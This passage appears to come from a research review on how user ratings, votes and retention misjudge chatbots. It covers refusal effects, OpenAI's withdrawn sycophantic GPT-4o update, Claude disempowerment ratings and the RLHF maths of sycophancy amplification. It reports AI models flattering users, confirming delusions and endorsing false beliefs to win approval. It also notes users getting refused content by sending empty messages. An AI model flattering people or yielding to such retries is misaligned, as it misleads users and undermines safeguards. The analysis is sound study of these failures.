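Ratings and votes are both opinions, whereas Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two public collections of chatbot conversations to examine what people did next. People who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. Simply comparing how often refused and answered users sent another message would therefore attribute to refusals some departures that would have happened anyway.

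Kireyev's solution relies on the randomness in how chatbots write. The same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another. Where that happens, chance plays a large part in who gets the refusal, much as it would in an experiment. The method has four steps:

1. Keep the conversations whose opening message a moderation filter scored as at least slightly risky.
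2. Have an AI label the model's first reply as a refusal or an answer, and record whether the user sent another message.
3. Represent each opening message as a list of 1,024 numbers that capture its meaning, so that similar requests have similar numbers.
4. Use these numbers and the risk score to predict two things for each conversation: *e*, the chance that the model would refuse, and *m*, the chance that the user would send another message if the model answered.

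Let *Y* be 1 if the user did send another message and 0 if not, and let *R* be the number of conversations with a refusal. The estimated effect of a refusal is then

effect = (1/*R*) × [sum of (*Y* − *m*) over refused requests − sum of *w*(*Y* − *m*) over answered requests]

where *w* = *e*/(1 − *e*). The first sum compares what people did after a refusal with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second corrects for errors in those predictions by checking them against people who did get an answer. It gives most weight to requests that the model was likely to refuse, since these most resemble the ones it did refuse.

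Ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo contained the same request, word for word, for an episode of an imaginary series based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and answered once. In one of the refused conversations, the predicted chance of another message after an answer was 29.3%. The user left, which contributes −0.293 to the total. In the conversation where the model answered, the predicted chance was 37.1%, but that user also left. This suggests that the predictions for such requests were too high, so the second sum adds back 0.367. Over all 36,410 conversations in that part of the data, refusals lowered the chance of another message by 13.4 percentage points.

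Kireyev had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, people were detectably less likely to continue after a refusal. The drops ranged from 2.9 percentage points for GPT-4o, in a sample chosen to contain many risky requests, to 17.4 for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. For the same version of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic, so the effect depends on the users and their requests as well as the model.

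The other six combinations showed no detectable effect. The estimates for GPT-4.1-mini, for GPT-4o-mini in ordinary traffic and for a version of Llama with no training as an assistant were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out a drop of more than about two and a half points. The estimates for Koala-13b and for GPT-4o-mini in the risky sample were negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals seemed to make people 8.2 points more likely to continue, but the uncertainty ranged from a drop of 5.9 points to a rise of 22.2.

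Of the GPT-3.5-turbo users' follow-up messages that contained text, 78% repeated the request or tried harder to get round the refusal. Of all their follow-ups, 41% were empty, which made the model try again, and it often produced what it had just refused. A company that counted messages would have recorded these attempts as engagement, even though the users were not enjoying themselves. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the apparent increase shrank to 1.9 points and was again indistinguishable from zero.

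Across the 13 combinations, more than three quarters of the follow-ups that contained text were attempts to get the refused material. Kireyev argues that the measured drops therefore understate how much refusals reduce satisfied use. This seems right for people who stay only to argue.

Leaving is also ambiguous. Some people presumably left in frustration, but others may have accepted the refusal or decided that the request was a bad idea. Some started again. One user asked GPT-4 Turbo the same question in two conversations within a month, then left the conversation where it refused and continued the one where it answered. The conversation with the refusal counts as a departure even though the person was still using the chatbot. The data cover only what happens within a conversation, so they can't show whether refusals drive people to another product.

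The estimates also assume that requests with similar numbers are in fact similar. If some detail of wording is more common among users who were about to leave and also makes a model more likely to refuse, the method will wrongly attribute their departures to the refusal. Kireyev calculates that in six of the 13 combinations, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to explain away the result. When a different AI labelled the refusals, the drops for the three GPT-4 versions remained, but some of the smaller effects were no longer statistically significant.

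All the conversations took place between April 2023 and July 2025, and none of the models is current. Users of the two research sites were also more likely than most people to be testing the chatbots. GPT-4.1-mini is the newest model with a precise estimate, and its refusals had almost no effect on whether people continued. That doesn't show that people have grown used to refusals, because almost all of that model's conversations in the sample came from repeat users, many of whom made very risky requests.

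### Different people in different roles

Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded refusals and Arena's voters rejected them, but each group might have judged as the other did in its place. The difference therefore doesn't show that anyone approved an assistant they would not choose for themselves. The crowdworkers were judging harm, while the voters were picking the answer they preferred. The crowdworkers' requests were deliberately provocative, whereas most of the requests behind the ethical refusals on Arena did not trigger a moderation filter. The two groups also judged different models.

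Some of the evidence comes from the same person answering two questions. Zheng and colleagues' participants marked a direct refusal down by 3.45 points for satisfaction and by 2.36 for ethical appropriateness, about a third less. Even on ethics, a refusal was not the preferred reply, and participants' willingness to use the chatbot again followed the same order as their satisfaction. People seem to reward refusals only when the question is even narrower, as when workers had to pick the more harmful answer.

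None of these studies recorded people choosing an assistant for their own use. An Arena vote does not commit the voter to a model. Zheng and colleagues' participants said whether they would use a chatbot again but did not have to do so, and the people in Kireyev's logs left no ratings to compare with their behaviour. A direct test would have the same people judge refusals of strangers' requests and then choose the assistant that would handle their own requests for the next month. People might well be stricter with strangers than with themselves, as many were about self-driving cars.

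### Refusals that protect someone else

A refusal can be right even if the person who receives it hates it. A man who wants to read his former partner's email will not give a refusal a good rating, and his former partner doesn't get to rate it. Pasch makes a similar point about children and other vulnerable people, and warns against treating users' votes as the correct answer on refusals. Kireyev says that companies should weigh the users they lose against the harm they prevent. On this view, it was worth having Anthropic's crowdworkers look for harm, since someone who just wants an answer has little reason to.

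This argument applies only to refusals that prevent harm, not to a refusal to tell a joke or explain a trick in a video game. Pasch's figure of 70% unflagged requests suggests that there were many such harmless cases, but it does not measure over-refusal, because an automatic filter can miss a dangerous request phrased in innocent words.

Refusals also have to be consistent to protect people. Kireyev's method works because models sometimes answer requests that they refuse at other times, and many GPT-3.5-turbo users got what they wanted by sending an empty message. Refusals this unreliable may still stop someone acting on impulse. But they mostly deter people who give up easily, and a burglar has more reason to keep asking about the front desk than a woman who delivers lunches does.

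## What records from deployed assistants show

Companies can observe far more people than an experimenter could recruit, and those people are using the assistant for their own purposes. Most companies publish little of what they find, with two partial exceptions. The first is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which the company and several journalists have described in detail. Users approved of this flattering version of ChatGPT and came back to it more often. The second is a study of conversations with Claude, which found that users approved of many conversations that could have misled them but gave low ratings to some that they had come to regret.

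### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes how OpenAI had trained it partly on users' choices. According to the report, ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. Early versions trained heavily on these choices were not much better at science or reasoning, but one did far better than expected when OpenAI tested it anonymously on Arena. Employees also credited this training with a large rise in ChatGPT's daily users. OpenAI kept using such choices to train later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

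In its April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that the assistant learned to please users because this was the easiest of its several rewards to increase. Lambert also wonders who presses thumbs-up, since people's reasons for doing so are harder to guess than the frustration that leads them to press thumbs-down.

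OpenAI then ran its usual offline tests on the new version. These use stored questions instead of live users and cover subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results were generally good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company had researchers studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

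The next step was A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a test of several candidate versions. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

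In the last check, which was informal, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone talked to HH and thought something was off, because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing and some worried more about tone and style. Both accounts may describe the same objections, since extravagant praise is partly a matter of tone, but OpenAI's makes the warning sound less clear.

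Users liked the version called HH, but a few experts had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI released it to everyone anyway on 24 and 25 April. Complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

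### Why both measures misled the company

Thumbs-up ratings and return visits both supported a version that OpenAI regretted releasing. An assistant that tells people their ideas are brilliant may get more of both because of that praise, so return visits are a poor check on ratings.

It is less clear what users as a whole thought of HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the most vocal users hated it, but neither they nor OpenAI give figures for the A/B test or for ratings after the launch. Perhaps most people went on liking it. When hundreds of millions of people use a version that wins 55% of comparisons, it can still annoy many of them, and an average would not show this. OpenAI also judged HH by more than its popularity. Its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

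In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This doesn't explain the first complaints very well, because they came in the first weekend, too early for people to have slowly tired of the flattery. It seems more likely that some people noticed the flattery because they were looking for it, as the soggy cereal question suggests, while people in the A/B test were busy with their own questions and had heard nothing about a new version. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggests that sycophancy probably results from having the same person write the request and judge the answer.

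HH's success also seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which extra flattery made people very slightly less keen to use the same chatbot again. But they added flattery to otherwise unchanged models, whereas OpenAI's engineers were also trying to improve GPT-4o's science, coding and intuition. In the experiment, people's willingness to reuse a chatbot depended more on which model it ran on than on how much it flattered them. Users may therefore have come back to HH for its other qualities and tolerated the praise. Lambert similarly suggests that the new version may have been a far better assistant for most purposes, failing only at personal reflection and debate.

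The testers were right about HH, but one launch is little evidence of how reliable such judgements are. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had objected to earlier versions that then caused no trouble. Lambert estimates that the company looks at hundreds of measurements before a release, and points out that researchers find it hard to set these aside because of a feeling.

### What OpenAI changed

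OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better ways to tell whether ChatGPT helped people in the long run, not only whether they liked an answer when they read it.

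The flattery continued after OpenAI withdrew HH and restored GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no outcry over GG comparable to the one over HH, although hundreds of millions of people used it. A company that relies mainly on users' complaints may catch a sudden increase in flattery but miss a gradual one.

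Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish that flattery caused the crises, or even that ChatGPT did. OpenAI and others consider the question open, according to the report that Low reposted. But some of the people in trouble came back for hours every day, and a company that counted only visits would have taken that as success.

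A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests the same. It combined a survey of more than 4,000 users with a month-long trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but even then, heavy use would be a misleading sign of how well these people were doing.

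### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and more willing to challenge delusions. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around GPT-4o's removal. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. These figures include the 6% that did both. One person who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal a huge blow. Lai also cites a student who told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

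The protests continued after the initial shock. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used an AI model to sort them by theme. People's reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o included the relationship they had formed with it over time, the shortcomings of its replacements and how OpenAI had made its decisions.

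These users preferred GPT-4o to a newer model they had tried. Many had used it for a long time, and some were still defending it in public months later. This makes it harder to dismiss their liking for it as a passing mistake. If its flattery was part of what they liked, their approval lasted much longer than a quick thumbs-up rating.

However, people who post under the slogan "keep 4o" are likely to want to keep it. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief or anger for an audience. Many posts objected to losing the choice of model, so some writers might have protested against the removal of any tool they were used to. The writers also weren't asking for HH, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier.

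OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. When it announced the retirement two weeks earlier, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, and even they had to select it instead of the default model. Wu notes that from September 2025 ChatGPT could also switch models when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. This may have led some people who liked GPT-4o for such conversations to stop selecting it. Because the hashtag posts overrepresent people who cared a great deal and the usage figure leaves out people who would have chosen GPT-4o if they could, neither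 measures what share of users would have picked it given a free choice.

OpenAI says the protests shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which it improved the personality and gave users more control over warmth and enthusiasm. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

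In December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The report that Low reposted says Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Evidently the company had concluded from the April update that it should keep training on approval, but with stronger checks.

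### Ratings of Claude conversations

OpenAI's account contains little about what people and ChatGPT discussed. Sharma and colleagues had the text of a very large number of conversations with Claude, and could relate what happened in some of them to the user's rating. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which an assistant leads people to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Since they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, they mostly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* to disempower the user.

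AI models did the classification, so that no researcher had to read anyone's conversations:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, set aside conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as requests for help with code, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion.
3. If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written.

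In a trial on conversations that people had also rated, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. With only four levels, this is a lenient standard, since a model that rated every conversation mild would meet it for all but the severe ones. The first step also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed to the second. The results are therefore better for comparing groups of conversations than for counting cases exactly.

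| What the assistant may distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases | Thumbs-up when the potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up when the distortion seemed to have occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user relies on it for all moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
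| Actions | The user leaves decisions in many areas of life to it | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

The frequencies, from Anthropic's summary of the study, are based on about 1.5 million conversations in one week of December 2025. Severe cases were rare partly because so many people use Claude for technical work. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The case of the woman with the lunch-delivery plan would not have counted as severe. If an assistant had accepted her sign-up figure without question, the conversation would probably have been rated mild or moderate.

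Signs that a distortion had actually occurred were rarer still. About 1 in 2,100 conversations suggested that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 that the user had acted against their own values. In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found no conversations in which a user's value judgements had clearly been distorted. They think all these figures are probably too low, because many people never tell the assistant what happened next.

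The ratings come from a separate collection of 563,612 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For all three kinds of distortion, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it did not arise just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

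Part of the difference might still be due to timing. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and potentially disempowering conversations became more common over the same period. Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings of these conversations with a single average for the whole period. Because more of these conversations date from the later months, their ratings would have been above that average even if users had rated them exactly like all others in the same month. This could account for at most about four percentage points of the difference.

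People may also have approved of these conversations because they got what they asked for. Anthropic stresses that Claude was not usually pushing anyone. Users asked questions such as "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answers with little resistance. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings were high either because ratings given on the spot are a poor guide to people's long-term interests, or because people have a lasting wish to let somebody else decide. If the second explanation is right, the ratings don't show a gap between approval and choice.

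### Regret, and its absence

The low ratings in the last column of the table look like evidence that people stop approving of advice once they have acted on it. Typically, someone sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or helped write, then came back upset. Users wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

But the way the researchers identified these cases explains much of the result. Regret was one of the signs they used to identify them with Opus, and someone who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. People who were glad they sent a drafted message would not usually count as having acted against their values. The low ratings therefore confirm that people who voice regret also tend to give bad ratings. They don't measure how often people who act on Claude's advice come to regret it,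 or show whether those who regretted it had approved of the advice when they got it.

False beliefs, by contrast, raised ratings. Users who seemed to have adopted them told Claude "you've opened my eyes" or thanked it for saving the day. Some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of what they now believed. Grateful users naturally give a thumbs-up, so the high ratings are no more surprising than the low ones, but they matter more in practice. A company that asked for a second rating after people had acted might learn about many regretted messages, but it would probably hear more praise from the people whose beliefs had become least accurate.

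### What the Claude records leave out

The ratings come only from users who pressed thumbs up or thumbs down, and they were probably more likely to do so after unusually good or bad conversations. Pressing either button also shares the conversation with Anthropic, so someone ashamed of a message to a former partner might prefer not to.

Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it. A man who presses thumbs-up on a confrontational letter to his brother, and never hears from his brother again, appears in the data as a satisfied user. If the lunch-delivery woman lost money on her plan and complained in a new conversation, the analysis would not link the two conversations.

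The researchers also looked for signs that people were drawn to the riskier conversations. For each subject, they compared its monthly share of the rated conversations with how often those conversations had disempowering potential. For subjects such as mental health, the two rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.92), while for software development they moved in opposite directions (−0.92). One would expect this if people kept returning for such conversations. But the data covered only about 14 months, and disempowering potential was rising generally, so any subject that was becoming more popular would tend to show a positive correlation, and any that was becoming less popular, as software was, a negative one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate users' preferences from other changes.

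The main limitation of the Claude records is that nobody randomly assigned people to a more or less deferential version. People who received complete scripts for a difficult conversation had usually asked for them, and there is no record of how they would have rated a reply that encouraged them to decide for themselves. Kireyev's study of refusals could compare people who had sent nearly the same request and received different replies. OpenAI's A/B test also had comparison groups, but it measured only votes, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and visits. To find out whether approval turns into regret, a company would have to give similar users different versions of an assistant and follow both groups until they had acted, for example by sending a letter or opening a business, and knew how it had turned out.

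## How the difference enters a reward model

A reward model's score includes any extra credit that raters gave for praise, and training against that score can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the assistant. Real preference data lean slightly towards agreement, partly because users are often right. Assistants also learn to flatter from sources other than ratings.

### From ratings to scores

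Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), it predicts that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training sets the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

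Suppose that the score raters' choices imply has two parts:

*r* = *u* + *b*

Here *u* is the answer's value in use (how well it serves the person who acts on it), and *b* is a bias (everything else that affects the rating). For the woman with the lunch-delivery plan, the candid answer might have *u* = 1.0 and *b* = 0. The flattering answer is less useful, but it does suggest names for the company, so it might have *u* = 0.6, with *b* = 0.8 from its praise.

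The flattering answer then scores 1.4 and the candid one 1.0. With a gap of 0.4, about 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer. If they had judged only by value in use, about 40% would have preferred it.

Nobody can observe *u* and *b* separately, and the boundary between them isn't always clear. For someone who has just quarrelled with a friend and wants comfort, kind words may be part of the answer's value. In the experiments on flattery, most people chose the flattering assistant for their own problems, so they might not agree that this preference was a bias.

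### From scores to behaviour

The last stage of training weighs high scores against the penalty for straying from the starting version. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting version gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) the probability after training. Training tries to maximise

(average of *r*(*y*)) − *β* × (average of ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)))

where both averages are over the trained assistant's answers. The second average measures how far the assistant has moved, and *β* sets the price of moving.

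At the best possible π, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. Adding probability to answer *y* changes the total at a rate of *r*(*y*) − *β* ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) − *β*, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(*y*) gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting *u* + *b* for *r* splits the exponential into e^(*u*/*β*) × e^(*b*/*β*), so training amplifies the bias in the same way as the value in use.

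Suppose the starting version gives the flattering and candid answers equally often, and *β* is 0.2. After training, the odds of flattery are e^(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4 to 1, which means that the assistant flatters 88% of the time. If the reward model had learned *u* alone, the odds would have been e^(−0.4/0.2), and the assistant would have flattered 12% of the time. The result depends heavily on *β*:

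| *β* | Flattery after training on raters' preferences | Flattery after training on value in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

When *β* is 1, the assistant flatters as often as raters chose flattery. With smaller values, training shifts the assistant further towards flattery, so it is seldom candid even though 40% of raters preferred candour.

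The result also depends on how often the starting version flattered. If it had done so 1% of the time, the same training with *β* at 0.2 would have raised this to just 7%. Training against a score can make an answer more common only if the assistant already gives it sometimes.

### Why more ratings do not help

If 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer to the candid one, a majority in a sample of ten will still prefer the candid answer about one time in six. With 100 ratings, the chance falls below 2%, and with 10,000 it is practically zero. Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the preference for flattery is real and more ratings only make the company more certain of it.

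A better analysis of the same ratings wouldn't separate usefulness from praise either, because a score of 1.4 made up of 0.6 for usefulness and 0.8 for praise leads to exactly the same choices as a score of 1.4 for usefulness alone. To tell them apart, the company would need another kind of evidence about the answers.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes this point more formally. It uses the same formula for the trained assistant, except that its *β* is the inverse of the one here, and it assumes a reward model with unlimited data and no limit on how well it can fit that data. Training can still increase sycophancy under these assumptions, so a shortage of ratings can't be the cause.

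Adding raters averages out individual tastes, but if most of them share a preference, taking a majority vote exaggerates it. When 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will prefer it 68% of the time.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues compare answers that agree with a user's false belief to answers that correct it. They prove that training increases agreement exactly when the average of e^(*r*/*β*) is higher among the agreeing answers, where *r* is an answer's reward score and a larger *β* means lighter training. When training is very light, agreement increases if the agreeing answers have the higher average score.

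Training can make agreement rarer even when raters prefer it most of the time. Suppose ten agreeing answers each compete with the same correction. Raters prefer nine of them to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they prefer it only 1% of the time. The reward model scores each of the nine 0.4 above the correction and the tenth 4.6 below it, so the agreeing answers score lower than the correction on average. Very light training would therefore make agreement slightly rarer. Heavier training would eliminate the tenth answer and favour the other nine, so the assistant would agree more than it did at the start.

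To see how often reward models favour agreement with users, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, or had the user object to the assistant's first answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

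They then had an assistant write several answers to each question and kept only the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the assistant agree with the mistake more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The 30% to 40% figure comes from answers written to instructions, however, and an assistant answering without them might produce a different mix.

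Shapira and colleagues also suggest subtracting a fixed penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the lunch-delivery example, this is 0.4, which would keep flattery at its starting level of 50%. Reducing flattery to 12% would take a penalty of 0.8, the full size of the bias, which can't be determined from the ratings. The remedy also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, including implied agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not train an assistant with it.

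### What preference data contain

An early attempt to measure the bias in real data came from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the data that the company's crowdworkers had produced in 2022. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated a weight for each feature with a formula much like Bradley-Terry:

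P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*α*₁*φ*₁ + … + *α*₂₃*φ*₂₃)))

Each *φ* is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each *α* is the feature's weight. With these weights, the formula predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, all else being equal.

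This analysis didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. An answer that agrees with a correct statement matches the user's beliefs, but it isn't sycophantic. Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to make this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They examined HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a newer data set in which people from five countries chose among four answers. They kept conversations in which the user had made a claim, then had an AI model judge whether the claim was valid and rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what the user had said.

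| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin (more minus less) | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Margin for valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
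| Margin for invalid claims about morals or other people | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

In all three data sets, raters leaned towards the more agreeable answer when the user had made a valid factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. Even so, a reward model trained on many examples in which the user was right could learn to score agreement highly in general, even when the user is wrong.

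For invalid claims about morals or other people, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel, Arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer (+23.4), while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one (−2.3). The researchers give no margins of error for these subsets, each of which has more than 100 comparisons. The −2.3 could easily be due to chance, but the +23.4 is probably too large for that.

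The researchers also counted comparisons in which only one of the two answers agreed with the user inappropriately. In Chatbot Arena, it was the preferred answer in 10.9% of comparisons and the other answer in 8.8%, a margin of about two points. The margin was similar in HH-RLHF and almost zero in Community Alignment.

These margins look small partly because most pairs didn't differ in this way. Among pairs that did, raters preferred the inappropriately agreeable answer about 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. If the reward model learned a 58% preference and nothing else about the two answers, training with *β* at 0.2 would raise it to 83%. This is only an illustration, because real answers differ in many other ways that affect the score, but it shows why a weak preference in the data may become stronger in training.

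All these figures depend on an AI model's judgement of what counts as agreement. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of people in about 92% of test cases. When two other AI models graded the same data, they often disagreed with the first about which answer in a pair was more agreeable, but the overall margins were still positive in all three data sets.

### How the question shapes the preference

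Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that a preference depends partly on how it is collected, including who the raters are, what examples they see and what kind of judgement the instructions call for. An Arena voter may simply pick the answer she likes. An annotator for Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, may think more about what a good answer ought to say. If so, a company could reduce agreement in its data by changing its raters and their instructions.

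The argument is plausible, and it fits the history of refusals at Anthropic, whose crowdworkers stopped favouring evasive answers after the company told them to stop. But the three data sets also differ in their conversations and answers. About 92% of the HH-RLHF conversations involved factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, where users talked much more about themselves. Arena had more users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and raters generally favoured agreement more in conversations with such users. The answers in Community Alignment varied less in how agreeable they were, so its annotators had fewer chances to show a preference. A proper test would give different raters the same pairs of answers with different instructions.

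Shapira and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, that raters reward agreement most when they wrote the request themselves. A rater who shares the user's mistaken belief will tend to think an answer endorsing it is correct, and a rater who is also the user always shares that belief. John Schulman suggested much the same cause of sycophancy. Arena's large margin for invalid moral claims fits this explanation, since voters there write their own prompts, but Shapira and colleagues present the explanation as a conjecture and didn't test it.

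### What reward models do with sycophantic answers

Researchers can also test a finished reward model by comparing its scores for a sycophantic answer and a truthful one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues did this with the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI judgements. They collected 266 common misconceptions and imagined a user stating each one.

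The reward model scored the sycophantic answers higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A bare correction tells the user only that she is wrong, so a rater might reasonably mark it down for being unhelpful. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answers scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had generated 4,096 versions of each and used another reward model to choose the best.

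Crowdworkers who compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections also usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and didn't necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves. Like the hurried evaluators who judged answers about long stories, some of them probably wanted the truth but failed to recognise it. In the formula, their mistakes would still count as part of *b*, since a persuasive falsehood gets credit it wouldn't deserve in use.

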